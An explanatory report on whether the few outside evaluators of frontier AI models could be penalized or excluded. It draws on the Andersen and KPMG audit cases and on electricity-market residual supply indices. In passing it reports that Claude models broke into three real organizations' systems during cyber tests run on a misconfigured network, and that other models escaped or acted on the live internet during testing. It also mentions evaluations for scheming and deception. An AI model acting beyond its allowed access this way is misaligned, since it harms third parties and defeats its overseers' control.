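# How a small field of AI evaluators can be kept open to sanction

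## Who tests frontier AI models, and how few they are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them, called frontier developers, test each new model for abilities and behavior that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network, or deceiving the people who supervise it. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its behavior, the risks the developer sees and the tests that support those judgments. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but some is done by evaluators, outside organizations that test a model or review the developer's safety claims. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5,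 it arranged outside tests of how long the model could work on its own, whether it would scheme against its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work and how well it could attack computer systems.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

People in this field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference matters once someone promises to hire an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization that runs it. Verification is the narrower task of confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit of a frontier developer combines the two. The auditor systematically examines the company's activities, records, technology and claims, with deep access to non-public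 material, and then gives a stated level of assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

Two pieces of work from 2026 show how wide this range is. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a July entry on the behavior of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol). Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming" (covertly pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend), and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

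METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a process much closer to an audit. Each participating developer gave METR, a nonprofit whose full name is Model Evaluation and Threat Research, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The developers also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR then wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved which non-public information could be released, and METR wrote the public version. METR designed the exercise to examine companies rather than single models, and to run periodically rather than at product launches. Some of this work involves reading documents and questioning developers more than testing models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"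 section* (2026), which examined part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic, drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three roles for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm the developer's work, investigate the same question by independent methods, or provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's own tests, especially when a model has come out just below a danger threshold. It can also mean checking whether a test measures the right thing, since a quiz on pathogens may only measure general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum describes the third role as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing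 specialized tests or adding capacity during busy periods. An organization that does this work for a developer one month and checks the developer's claims the next has to manage its working relationship with the company it is checking.

How much an evaluator can find depends on what the developer lets it see. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testing as of January 2026 was "black-box", meaning the evaluator sends the model inputs and studies the outputs without seeing the model's internal workings or training data. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. METR's exercise a month or two later went well beyond that, at least for the developers that took part, but it was a special arrangement that the developers could have declined.

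Outside evaluators are needed because a developer judging its own model is also trying to sell it. A government, an insurer or a company thinking of building on the model could in principle run its own checks, but few have the skills and almost none have the access. Developers withhold many of the relevant details, sometimes for good reason, since a full account of a model's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. These parties therefore rely on evaluators' findings. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how regulators follow evaluation results through public leaderboards, technical reports and audits, while investors and foundations allocate money partly on benchmark scores. There is some evidence that the results deserve attention. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which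 the developers then fixed.

Bad work is also hard to spot because many evaluations depend on unpublished prompts, particular experts or software settings that nobody wrote down in full. Brundage and colleagues conclude that outsiders often have almost no way to check these evaluations independently. When a system card says that a respected evaluator found nothing alarming, readers can rarely tell whether the search was careful or hasty.

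### The organizations

The best-known private evaluators are nonprofits. METR is the most prominent, and Brundage and colleagues put its staff at between 21 and 50 in January 2026. Transluce focuses on white-box methods, which examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. SecureBio assesses whether models could help cause biological harm. These three and five other groups, including the research organization RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. One of its early products was a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* summarizes them as covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. All eight founding members are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

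Other specialists work on a single kind of risk. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, and Irregular, a security company, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Another group, including FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, tries to break through the safeguards that developers put around their models. Whether an evaluator is a company or a nonprofit is less informative here than its size. Brundage and colleagues counted Apollo among the nonprofits at the start of 2026, with 15 to 20 staff, but its work for OpenAI looks much like what a commercial laboratory would do. A team that small cannot lose many people, or take on many models at once, before the work suffers.

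Consultancies and assurance firms are the newcomers. Assurance firms check other companies' accounts, computer security or handling of personal data against published standards. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, now sells accredited AI assurance, and in September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture for outside safety evaluations. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, described the choice as the first step in a plan by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. Accenture employs far more people than all the specialist evaluators together, but this doesn't show that the shortage is over, because few of its people may be able to find out whether a frontier model is deceiving its testers. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman and has an interest in the matter, acknowledges in *Schellman CEO* that neither a technical nor an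 assurance background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. She says technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers think, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence.

Governments also test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, which makes it the largest body in the field with a published size. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but with "substantially fewer resources", according to Brundage and colleagues. Japan, Singapore, Canada and several other governments work with them in an international network that runs joint testing exercises, though most of these governments publish little about what they find.

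Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. They call the figure rough, and it leaves out the consultancies. Even if the true number is now two or three times as large, it is a small workforce for checking a whole industry.

### How much of the testing comes from outside

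*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a mapping study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the best evidence of how much outside testing reaches the public record. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organization that carried it out and to that organization's funders. Developers had done 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 for everyone else, or a little over two per system card.

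The study found few visible outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in the cards of different developers. This overlap is probably the more important finding for penalties, because when several developers rely on the same few evaluators, the disgrace or bankruptcy of one evaluator would affect all of them at once rather than a single company.

Funding is also concentrated, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly supporting the evaluators. Some overlap would arise by chance in a field this small, but the study found significantly more concentration than chance allocation would produce. Some evaluators also take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Epoch AI, a research group that builds difficult tests for AI models, openly lists its larger engagements in *Support us*. They include developing FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark,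 for OpenAI, later auditing the benchmark's data, and evaluating models for Google DeepMind. Epoch also lists helping METR, another evaluator, build a software engineering benchmark, so evaluators in this field are sometimes one another's clients.

The mapping is limited mainly by what evaluators and funders disclose, and it is unclear which way this biases the result. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. There may therefore be more evaluators than the cards identify, or the unnamed assessors may be the same familiar organizations, which would make the field even more concentrated than it looks. Undisclosed funding creates the same uncertainty. Counting evaluations also gives an afternoon's benchmark run the same weight as weeks of expert probing, so the 68% figure does not measure the developers' share of the effort.

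Outside scrutiny of AI is scarce only in some areas. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML paper, examined reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and drew on 248 third-party sources and 186 release reports from developers. In that area, the developers' own reporting is sparse. The difference is probably due to access. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot for bias, but testing whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen requires the developer's permission, rare expertise and secure facilities. The shortage of outside testers is specific to this second kind of work, which is also the kind governments most want done.

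### Six companies promise to hire auditors

Demand for that work is growing quickly. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI; the White House now lists SpaceX instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Developers should monitor their models during training and deployment, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

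The accord set no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026," in the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

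Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the accord carries no penalties, so nothing happens to a company that misses the date. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, classes it as self-regulation. The accord does leave open that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A bigger problem for this report is that, as Desai notes, the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She sells the accredited assessments that would fill this gap, but the gap is real, and two developers could keep the same promise with work of very different quality.

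By early December, none of the six appeared to have named an auditor hired under the accord. Anthropic chose Accenture ten days before the signing, and it is unclear whether Anthropic means to count that choice.

Whether the field can absorb six new contracts depends on how deep the audits go. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. They judged that evaluators could probably cover the industry at the lower levels by drawing in talent from neighboring fields, but could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest. Since the accord names no level, all six companies may well find an auditor by New Year's Eve, but the shortage would then make the audits shallower. Some of the new demand will also come from Meta and xAI, which had used outside assessors less consistently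 than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Other plans are bringing outside testing a little closer to being a requirement, and they draw on the same pool of people. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment, similar to the self-regulator that polices American stockbrokers. In Europe, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already get independent external evaluations, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Some American states have begun to write rules for AI auditors.

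Evaluators miss things, as testers in every field do, and sooner or later one of these few will be careless or soften a finding to keep a client. What happens then if the developers and governments that rely on that evaluator have no other to use?

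## The argument that some firms are too few to fail

Regulators of financial auditing faced this problem two decades ago. American public companies must hire an outside firm to check their accounts, and at the start of 2002 only five firms were large enough to audit the biggest companies. That year prosecutors criminally charged one of the five, and the firm collapsed. Three years later they chose not to prosecute another, although it admitted to a fraud worth billions of dollars. The argument that firms can be too few to punish rests mainly on the contrast between these two decisions.

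### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting problems began to emerge in October 2001. On October 17 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, told Enron that it had opened an inquiry. Six days later, according to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), Andersen's Enron team began destroying documents on a large scale. The shredding continued until the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena in November. A grand jury indicted the firm for obstructing justice on March 14, 2002, and a trial jury convicted it in June. SEC rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies unless the agency granted a waiver, which it had never promised to do. Andersen closed its public audit practice at the end of August, by which time its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.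 The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had misstated the law (O'Connell and Patry, *Andersen v. U.S*), but too late to revive the firm.

Brickey thinks the prosecutors had good reason to charge Andersen. Only four months before Enron's troubles became public, Andersen had settled SEC fraud charges over its audits of another client, Waste Management, by paying $7 million and accepting a permanent court order against further violations. By the time the SEC announced those penalties, Andersen had promoted one of the partners the agency was suspending, and he wrote the policy on keeping and destroying records that became central to the Enron case. Andersen asked for a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors put a criminal charge on hold and drop it if the company meets their conditions. The talks failed largely because Andersen would not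 admit guilt as a firm.

KPMG got such an agreement in August 2005. It had sold fraudulent tax shelters to wealthy clients, and its staff had hidden the shelters from the tax authorities. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) puts the phony losses at $11 billion or more and the evaded taxes at $2.5 billion or more. KPMG admitted the fraud. Of the $456 million it paid, $128 million was its fees from the shelters, $228 million replaced taxes the government could no longer collect because KPMG had stalled, and $100 million was a civil fine. The firm also gave up two areas of tax practice and accepted a government-appointed monitor for three years. Prosecutors charged nine individuals, including KPMG's former deputy chairman. After the agreement expired at the end of 2006, a judge dismissed the charge against the firm, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops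 criminal case against KPMG*.

Between the two decisions, GAO, the investigative office of Congress, studied how few large audit firms were left. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that the remaining four audited over 78% of American public companies, or 99% measured by sales. In GAO's survey of large companies, 94% of those that answered said they had three or fewer alternatives if they wanted to change auditors, and 88% would not consider a firm outside the four. GAO also simulated a merger of the next five firms and found that, even under the best assumptions, their share of the market rose only from 8.6% to 11.2%. It found no evidence that the shortage of firms had weakened price competition, but it warned regulators about firms coming to believe they were "too few to fail".

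### Scarcity, contagion and size

A firm is too few to fail when too few others could take over its work. For example, if a company with six employees holds the only license to inspect ski lifts in a mountain region, closing it would stop the lifts. Its closure would not endanger any bank, and its size would not deter a prosecutor. A second licensed inspector would solve the problem.

Too big to fail is a different condition, in which a firm's collapse would spread damage through unpaid debts, falling prices or panic. Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that the Federal Reserve helped to rescue in 1998, is an example. Its investors could have taken their money to many other funds, but officials stepped in because they feared its failure would set off a market crash, and having more investment funds would not have reduced that risk.

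"Too big to jail" describes prosecutors' reluctance to convict a large organization, often because a conviction would hurt innocent people. Andersen benefited from this reluctance in 1996, when there were still six large audit firms and nobody needed to protect the supply of auditors. It had worked for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company that went bankrupt because of fraud. Brickey writes that prosecutors deferred the charges against Andersen partly to spare innocent employees and partly because they had no evidence of wrongdoing across the whole firm.

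Several of these conditions can hold for the same firm, and probably do for the large audit firms, but they need different remedies. Training more auditors makes each audit firm easier to replace, but it doesn't help the 28,000 people who work at the firm under indictment.

### Cunningham's argument

Cunningham (2006), a law professor, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Too Big to Fail*. Despite the title, he is mostly concerned with the scarcity of audit firms. He doubts that one firm's failure would spread like a bank run, although he allows that frightened investors and fleeing clients might cause something similar.

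Cunningham begins by arguing that removing a large firm leaves companies with fewer alternatives. If a company uses one large firm for its audit and another for consulting, it has two others to turn to when there are four, but only one when there are three. Often it has fewer, because the large firms specialize by industry and some know little about its business. Smaller firms lack the staff to fill the gap. He thinks scholars can reasonably disagree about whether eight large firms are better than five or four, but that nobody could seriously defend three as the ideal number.

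A government that sees this will be tempted to hold back when one of the four commits a crime, and Cunningham reads the KPMG agreement as a sign that the government did hold back. The firms can see this too, and he thinks it would "not be irrational" for auditors to conclude that the government would never let the number of firms fall to three. A few members of a single audit team can ruin an audit if they think the firm is safe whatever happens, even if the head office doesn't share that belief.

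Cunningham expected firms that believe they are too few to fail to take bigger risks and do laxer audits. This is moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when others bear the consequences of failure. He feared that Andersen's end and KPMG's survival might together be harming audits more than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the reform law that followed Enron, was improving them. He proposed restructuring the industry around compulsory insurance of financial statements, so that a guilty firm could fail without disrupting the markets.

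The reasoning can be put as a product of three numbers:

*expected penalty = chance of detection × chance the authority acts × size of the penalty*

Suppose a firm can save $20 million by doing thinner audits. It has a 20% chance of getting caught, the authority punishes half of the offenders it catches, and the punishment costs $500 million. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $50 million, so thin audits don't pay. Now suppose a rival has closed and the authority dares to punish only 5% of the offenders it catches. The expected penalty drops to $5 million, and the firm profits from thin audits even though the law and the inspectors haven't changed.

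An authority can also hold back by choosing a smaller penalty, which is closer to what happened with KPMG. If the firm had known in advance that detection would cost it $456 million, it would still have come out ahead on average from its $128 million in fees as long as the chance of getting caught was below 28%. That calculation leaves out the tax business it had to give up and the cost of the monitor, so the true break-even point was lower. Even a payment this large can deter rather little when detection is unlikely.

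### How Andersen died

Andersen's clients found other auditors. GAO counted 1,085 that changed firms between October 2001 and December 2002, and only one client with assets above $5 billion went to a firm outside the remaining four. GAO found no evidence that the industry's consolidation had directly affected the securities markets or companies' ability to raise capital. The one removal on record was therefore bearable, at least with some temporary relief for the clients. Cunningham responds that going from four firms to three would be much worse than going from five to four. That seems right given how little choice large companies already had, but it is still a prediction.

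It is harder to say whether the indictment caused Andersen's collapse or whether its clients would have left anyway. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that about 95% of the clients in his sample did not switch auditors until after the indictment. This is the best evidence that the criminal charge was decisive, because the destruction of documents had been public since January 10 and nearly all of these clients stayed through two months of scandal.

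The timing isn't conclusive, though. Many companies close their books in December, and a company in the middle of an audit has an ordinary reason to wait until spring before changing auditors. *An Examination of Auditor Choice using Evidence from Andersen's Demise* also puts more weight on early departures, reporting that many clients dismissed Andersen soon after Enron's bankruptcy while many others stayed until its audit practice closed. The two accounts may differ mainly in emphasis, since 5% of more than a thousand clients would still be dozens of companies. Rivals were also recruiting Andersen's clients, and a senior employee at Deloitte & Touche told Time that his firm was "going after Andersen companies dead-on."

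An audit firm can also collapse without being indicted. Laventhol & Horwath, a smaller competitor of the large firms, dissolved in 1991 after a series of damage awards, and Cunningham adds that its bad reputation had made it almost impossible to find new clients. The legal scholar Samuel Buell, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, describes Andersen as "already gravely wounded" by Enron, and notes that the oil company BP and the engineering company Siemens survived their own criminal cases. Enron probably left Andersen too weak to survive a charge that a healthier firm might have withstood.

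*Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) goes further and argues that prosecutors drew the wrong lesson from the case. Markoff found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. This is strong evidence against the idea that prosecution usually destroys a company, but weaker evidence about auditors. Andersen was a partnership with no traded shares, so it falls outside the finding. A conviction also threatened its legal right to do its main work, whereas Siemens could go on selling turbines with a criminal record. Prosecutors may have offered deferred prosecution to the companies they thought a conviction would ruin, which would make convictions look safer than they are.

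### Why prosecutors spared KPMG

Cunningham infers from the outcome that the shortage of audit firms protected KPMG. The government's own explanation only partly supports him. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, Gonzales (2005) said that convicting an organization can harm innocent workers and "even have an impact on the national economy." He didn't mention how few audit firms there were. He may have been referring to the shortage tactfully when he mentioned the economy, since prosecutors would hardly want to announce that they couldn't punish a firm because there were so few others. But concern for workers is a too-big-to-jail reason, and the Justice Department had been lenient with Andersen for that reason in 1996, when the market had six large firms.

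KPMG also differed from Andersen in ways unrelated to the number of competitors. It admitted guilt as a firm, which Andersen refused to do. Its crime concerned tax shelters, and the SEC (2005) stressed on the day of the agreement that the matter stemmed from past services by KPMG's tax practice. Andersen had obstructed an investigation into one of its own audits while under a court order to obey the securities laws. Prosecutors might well have settled with Andersen if it had been as compliant as KPMG, and they might have indicted KPMG, leaving three firms, if it had been as defiant as Andersen. Two cases that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered. The scarcity of audit firms probably had some influence in 2005, since GAO had urged regulators two years earlier to consider how penalties would affect the audit market, but the record doesn't establish that it was decisive.

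### Whether protected auditors took less care

The claim that firms respond to leniency by doing worse work has the least evidence. KPMG's tax fraud can't support it, because the fraud began in 1996, when there were six large firms and Andersen's collapse was years away. The lax auditing of the 1990s that Cunningham describes can't support it either, for the same reason. Auditors had other reasons to go easy on their clients, such as the consulting work those clients could give them.

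The limited evidence from the years just after Andersen's collapse suggests, if anything, that auditors became more careful. Cunningham himself reports that over 1,460 public companies changed auditors in 2003, the most in at least five years, and that many did so because the auditor thought the client too risky or raised its fees to match the risk. Only four large firms were left by then. New legal duties and recent memories of Enron could explain this caution, and it came before the KPMG agreement, so it doesn't refute Cunningham. But it does show that other pressures can outweigh any security a firm feels from being one of so few.

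Reputation is one of those pressures. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan) found that about a quarter of the audit firm ChuoAoyama's clients left when Japan's financial regulator suspended it for two months in 2006. Lawsuits against auditors play almost no role in Japan, so the clients were probably reacting to the firm's damaged name. But reputation only works if clients and investors can tell good auditors from bad ones. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After allowing for size, region, time and industry, it found no evidence that Andersen's clients did so more or less often than other large auditors' clients. *Andersen's Tolerance Toward Aggressive Financial Reporting* (Vermeer, 2005) instead measured the part of reported profit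 that depends on managers' judgment, and found no significant difference across 1,288 companies in a single year.

Both measures are crude, since a company corrects its accounts only if somebody notices the error. Still, they suggest that Andersen, which the market lost in 2002, was a fairly typical large auditor, and that rivals with similar records kept their clients. If so, most of the benefit of removing Andersen had to come from warning the other firms, and Cunningham feared that the KPMG agreement had cancelled that warning.

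Private plaintiffs can also sue firms that prosecutors are afraid to charge. Cunningham discusses legal scholar Eric Talley's model of the chance that securities suits would drive at least one of the four large firms out of business. Assuming a firm could survive any bill up to $500 million, the risk was 2.2% with five suits and 23.2% with twenty. In the example above, a firm that expected detection to bring $150 million in private damages as well would face another $30 million in expected costs (20% of $150 million). Adding the $5 million from the timid authority brings the total to $35 million, which exceeds the $20 million saved by thin audits, so the moral hazard disappears. Whether a scarce firm becomes careless therefore depends a good deal on penalties that the authority doesn't control.

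GAO favored holding partners and employees responsible, where appropriate, rather than the entire firm. Prosecutors took this course with KPMG, but a federal court ruled in June 2006 that the government's pressure on KPMG had led the firm to violate the defendants' constitutional rights. Cunningham writes that all the individual indictments had been dismissed, but the Los Angeles Times reported that 16 former partners and two other people still faced charges after the firm's own case ended. The threat of prison surely makes the partner who signs an audit more careful, but it has less effect on decisions that no single partner makes, such as how many people the firm trains or how many clients it takes on.

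*Indicting Corporations Revisited* argues that a combination of civil penalties would have been fairer and more efficient than prosecuting Andersen as a whole. The Waste Management case counts against this view, because Andersen was censured, fined and put under a court order in that case, yet was shredding documents within months. Penalties short of removal may need a credible threat of removal to work.

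### From audit firms to AI evaluators

AI evaluators have little in common with the large audit firms except that there are few of them. Nobody would spare METR or Apollo Research, which have a few dozen employees at most, to protect the national economy, and their staff could probably find other work within weeks. The reasons Gonzales gave for leniency toward KPMG hardly apply to organizations of this size, so scarcity is the only one of the three conditions that could protect them. Accenture is an exception because it is large enough to raise the same concerns about innocent employees.

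Being small also makes an evaluator easy to destroy by accident. KPMG survived paying $456 million, but a nonprofit with 20 employees might not survive a modest fine or a few months without work. An authority that only wants to issue a warning could therefore force the evaluator to close. If the authority knows this, the scarcity of evaluators will make it hesitate over mild penalties as well as severe ones.

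Cunningham's argument also depends on a legal requirement that barely exists in AI. Removing an auditor was disruptive because its clients still had to have their accounts audited. Neither the White House accord nor the EU's code of practice imposes as strict a requirement. If an evaluator disappeared, a developer could in most cases release its model with less testing. That would harm the public but give the developer little reason to plead for the evaluator's survival. If a law made outside testing a condition of release, every week without an evaluator would cost the developer money, and the developer, its investors and its customers would complain to the authority.

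AI evaluators also have different motives for careless work than auditors do. Partners in an audit firm share its profits, so they can earn more by doing thin audits. A nonprofit evaluator has no owners to enrich, and many of its staff presumably chose the work because they worry about AI. But they still have deadlines and too few colleagues, and they need the developer's permission to see its next model. An evaluator that felt safe from punishment might take on more models than it could test properly, or accept less access than the job required, even if nobody meant to do bad work. Lawsuits probably offer less protection here than in auditing, because investors in a fraudulent company can add up what they lost, while few people could yet prove a loss from a poor AI evaluation.

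The chance of detection may be the biggest difference between auditing and AI evaluation. Auditors' mistakes are often discovered when a company corrects its accounts or goes bankrupt, while outsiders can rarely check an AI evaluation. Suppose that losing its accreditation would cost an evaluator $10 million and that bad work has a 2% chance of being discovered. If new competitors made the authority willing to act in half of detected cases instead of one in twenty, the expected penalty would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Also raising the chance of detection to 20% would bring it to $1 million. More evaluators would make punishment more likely, but this would deter little bad work unless bad evaluations were also easier to detect.

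Counting organizations is also a poor way to measure scarcity. GAO found industries in which two audit firms held well over 70% of the audited assets, so a company with four nominal choices of auditor could have only two realistic ones. AI evaluators probably specialize in a similar way. The same evaluator may be easy to replace for running a published benchmark but impossible to replace for investigating whether an unreleased model is deceiving its testers.

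## A test for whether an evaluator can be removed

An evaluator is sanctionable if an authority can penalize it, up to permanent exclusion, and still get all required testing done. This requires someone with the power to penalize the evaluator, a way to prove its fault, and other evaluators that can take over its work in time. If any of these is missing, an evaluator can escape a penalty it deserves.

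Prosecutors had the power to charge KPMG, and the firm had admitted the fraud, so the only doubt was whether other firms could replace it. If the shortage of audit firms influenced the prosecutors' decision, better evidence or a tougher law would have made no difference.

There may be no authority that can remove an evaluator, even when its misconduct is proven and others could replace it. Suppose an AI evaluator admits that it copied last year's results into this year's report, and two competitors offer to redo the tests. If the evaluator works under a private contract and holds no accreditation, an authority has nothing to take away from it. The developer can stop hiring it, but a developer can do that after an honest report too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that oversees American audit firms, with the power to fine evaluators and revoke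 their accreditation.

### Proving the fault

A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove an evaluator's fault. Starting in April, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during hacking tests run with Irregular, a security company. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company noticed until late July. Anthropic checked only because OpenAI had just disclosed a different escape by its own models, and it reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the six involved.

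The technical cause is now public. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive acknowledged that the tests ran without properly configured isolation controls. It is less clear who was to blame. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and lists checks that both could have done better. It also chose to handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to get engineers to speak openly, but an authority wanting to penalize Irregular would need to know who was supposed to check the connection. The contract might specify this, but Brundage and colleagues note that such contracts are typically confidential.

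People outside the companies had even less information. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported in August that Irregular would not say whether the flaw had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google was a fourth affected client. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular had told all four developers about the problem in late July, and they disclosed it separately, with Google last.

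This fault was also relatively easy to detect, because it left traces on other people's computers. Even so, the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. A shallow test for knowledge of biological weapons might leave no trace.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would probably expose some shallow work, but the second auditor might find more simply because it is more skilled, not because the first was careless. The second auditor would also have to come from the same small pool, so investigating one evaluator takes up time that the others might need to take over its work.

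### A measure from electricity markets

Whether other evaluators could take over the work is partly arithmetic, and electricity market monitors have a method for it. A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and most customers barely cut back when the wholesale price jumps. If the grid can't meet demand without one company's power plants, that company can charge almost anything the rules allow.

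The California ISO runs most of California's grid. The California ISO's *Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (1999) describes a measure called the residual supply index, which in simplified notation is:

*residual supply index = (total supply − one supplier's supply) ÷ total demand*

A supplier with an index below 1 is pivotal, because the others can't meet demand without it. In the report's example, buyers need 1,000 megawatts and six firms together offer 1,200. The largest firm offers 400, so the others can supply only 800, and its index is 0.8. Buyers have to get at least 200 megawatts from this firm at any price up to the legal cap of $250. The firm would earn $50,000 for those 200 megawatts at the cap, compared with $10,000 if its competitors set the price at $50.

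A pivotal evaluator could use the same kind of power to escape punishment.

*Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index* (Sheffrin, 2002) argues that a ratio is more useful than a yes or no because a supplier can still push up prices when the other suppliers have only slightly more capacity than the market needs. Sheffrin therefore proposed, as a figure for discussion, that the index should exceed 1.1 in 95% of the hours in a year.

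Economists disagree about how well the residual supply index predicts prices. *What Does the Evidence Really Say about the Residual Supply Index?* (Arnedillo, 2011) argues that the index's apparent success may come from analytical and modeling errors. This disagreement matters less for evaluators, because the calculation only has to show whether enough capacity would remain after one is removed. But the claim that an authority will be lenient with a pivotal evaluator is also a prediction about behavior, and there is less evidence for it than there is about electricity prices.

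### Five invented evaluators

This application of the index to AI testing is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose evaluators A to E can do 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of testing a month, and the rules require 24. Each evaluator's residual supply ratio is the combined capacity of the other four divided by 24.

| Evaluator | Capacity | Capacity of the other four | Residual supply ratio |
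|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0.83 |
| B | 8 | 22 | 0.92 |
| C | 6 | 24 | 1.00 |
| D | 4 | 26 | 1.08 |
| E | 2 | 28 | 1.17 |

A and B are pivotal. Excluding A would leave four units of required testing undone every month. The authority could exclude D or E. In theory it could also exclude C, but the remaining evaluators would then have no time to spare.

The five evaluators have six units more than the rules require, so the authority could suspend up to six of A's ten units. Suspending half of A's work would leave 25 units against the 24 required, a feasible ratio of 1.04. If a government institute held four units in reserve, the ratio without A would rise from 0.83 to exactly 1. The institute would also need oversight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing, in which a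 Claude model took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

Each exclusion also makes the next one harder. Once the authority has excluded D, the other four evaluators have 26 units. C, which the authority could have excluded before, is now pivotal, with a ratio of 20/24. The authority could still exclude only E, which would leave exactly 24 units. After watching D lose its accreditation, C might conclude that it is now safer. Cunningham feared that the surviving audit firms would reach the same conclusion.

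The California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) repeats the calculation without the two largest suppliers and then without the three largest, because a few large suppliers may push up prices together. For evaluators, the reason to remove several at once would be that they might share a fault. If A and B both relied on the same defective test, an authority might want to suspend both, but the other three could do only half of the required work.

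### The specialist bottleneck

The total can hide a shortage in one kind of testing. Suppose that only B and E can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. B can do four units of this work and E can do two, and the rules require five. Together their ratio is 6/5, or 1.2. Without E it falls to 4/5, or 0.8, and without B it falls to 2/5, or 0.4. The authority therefore can't remove either one without leaving some of the required biological testing undone, even though E is the smallest evaluator and looked like the easiest to exclude.

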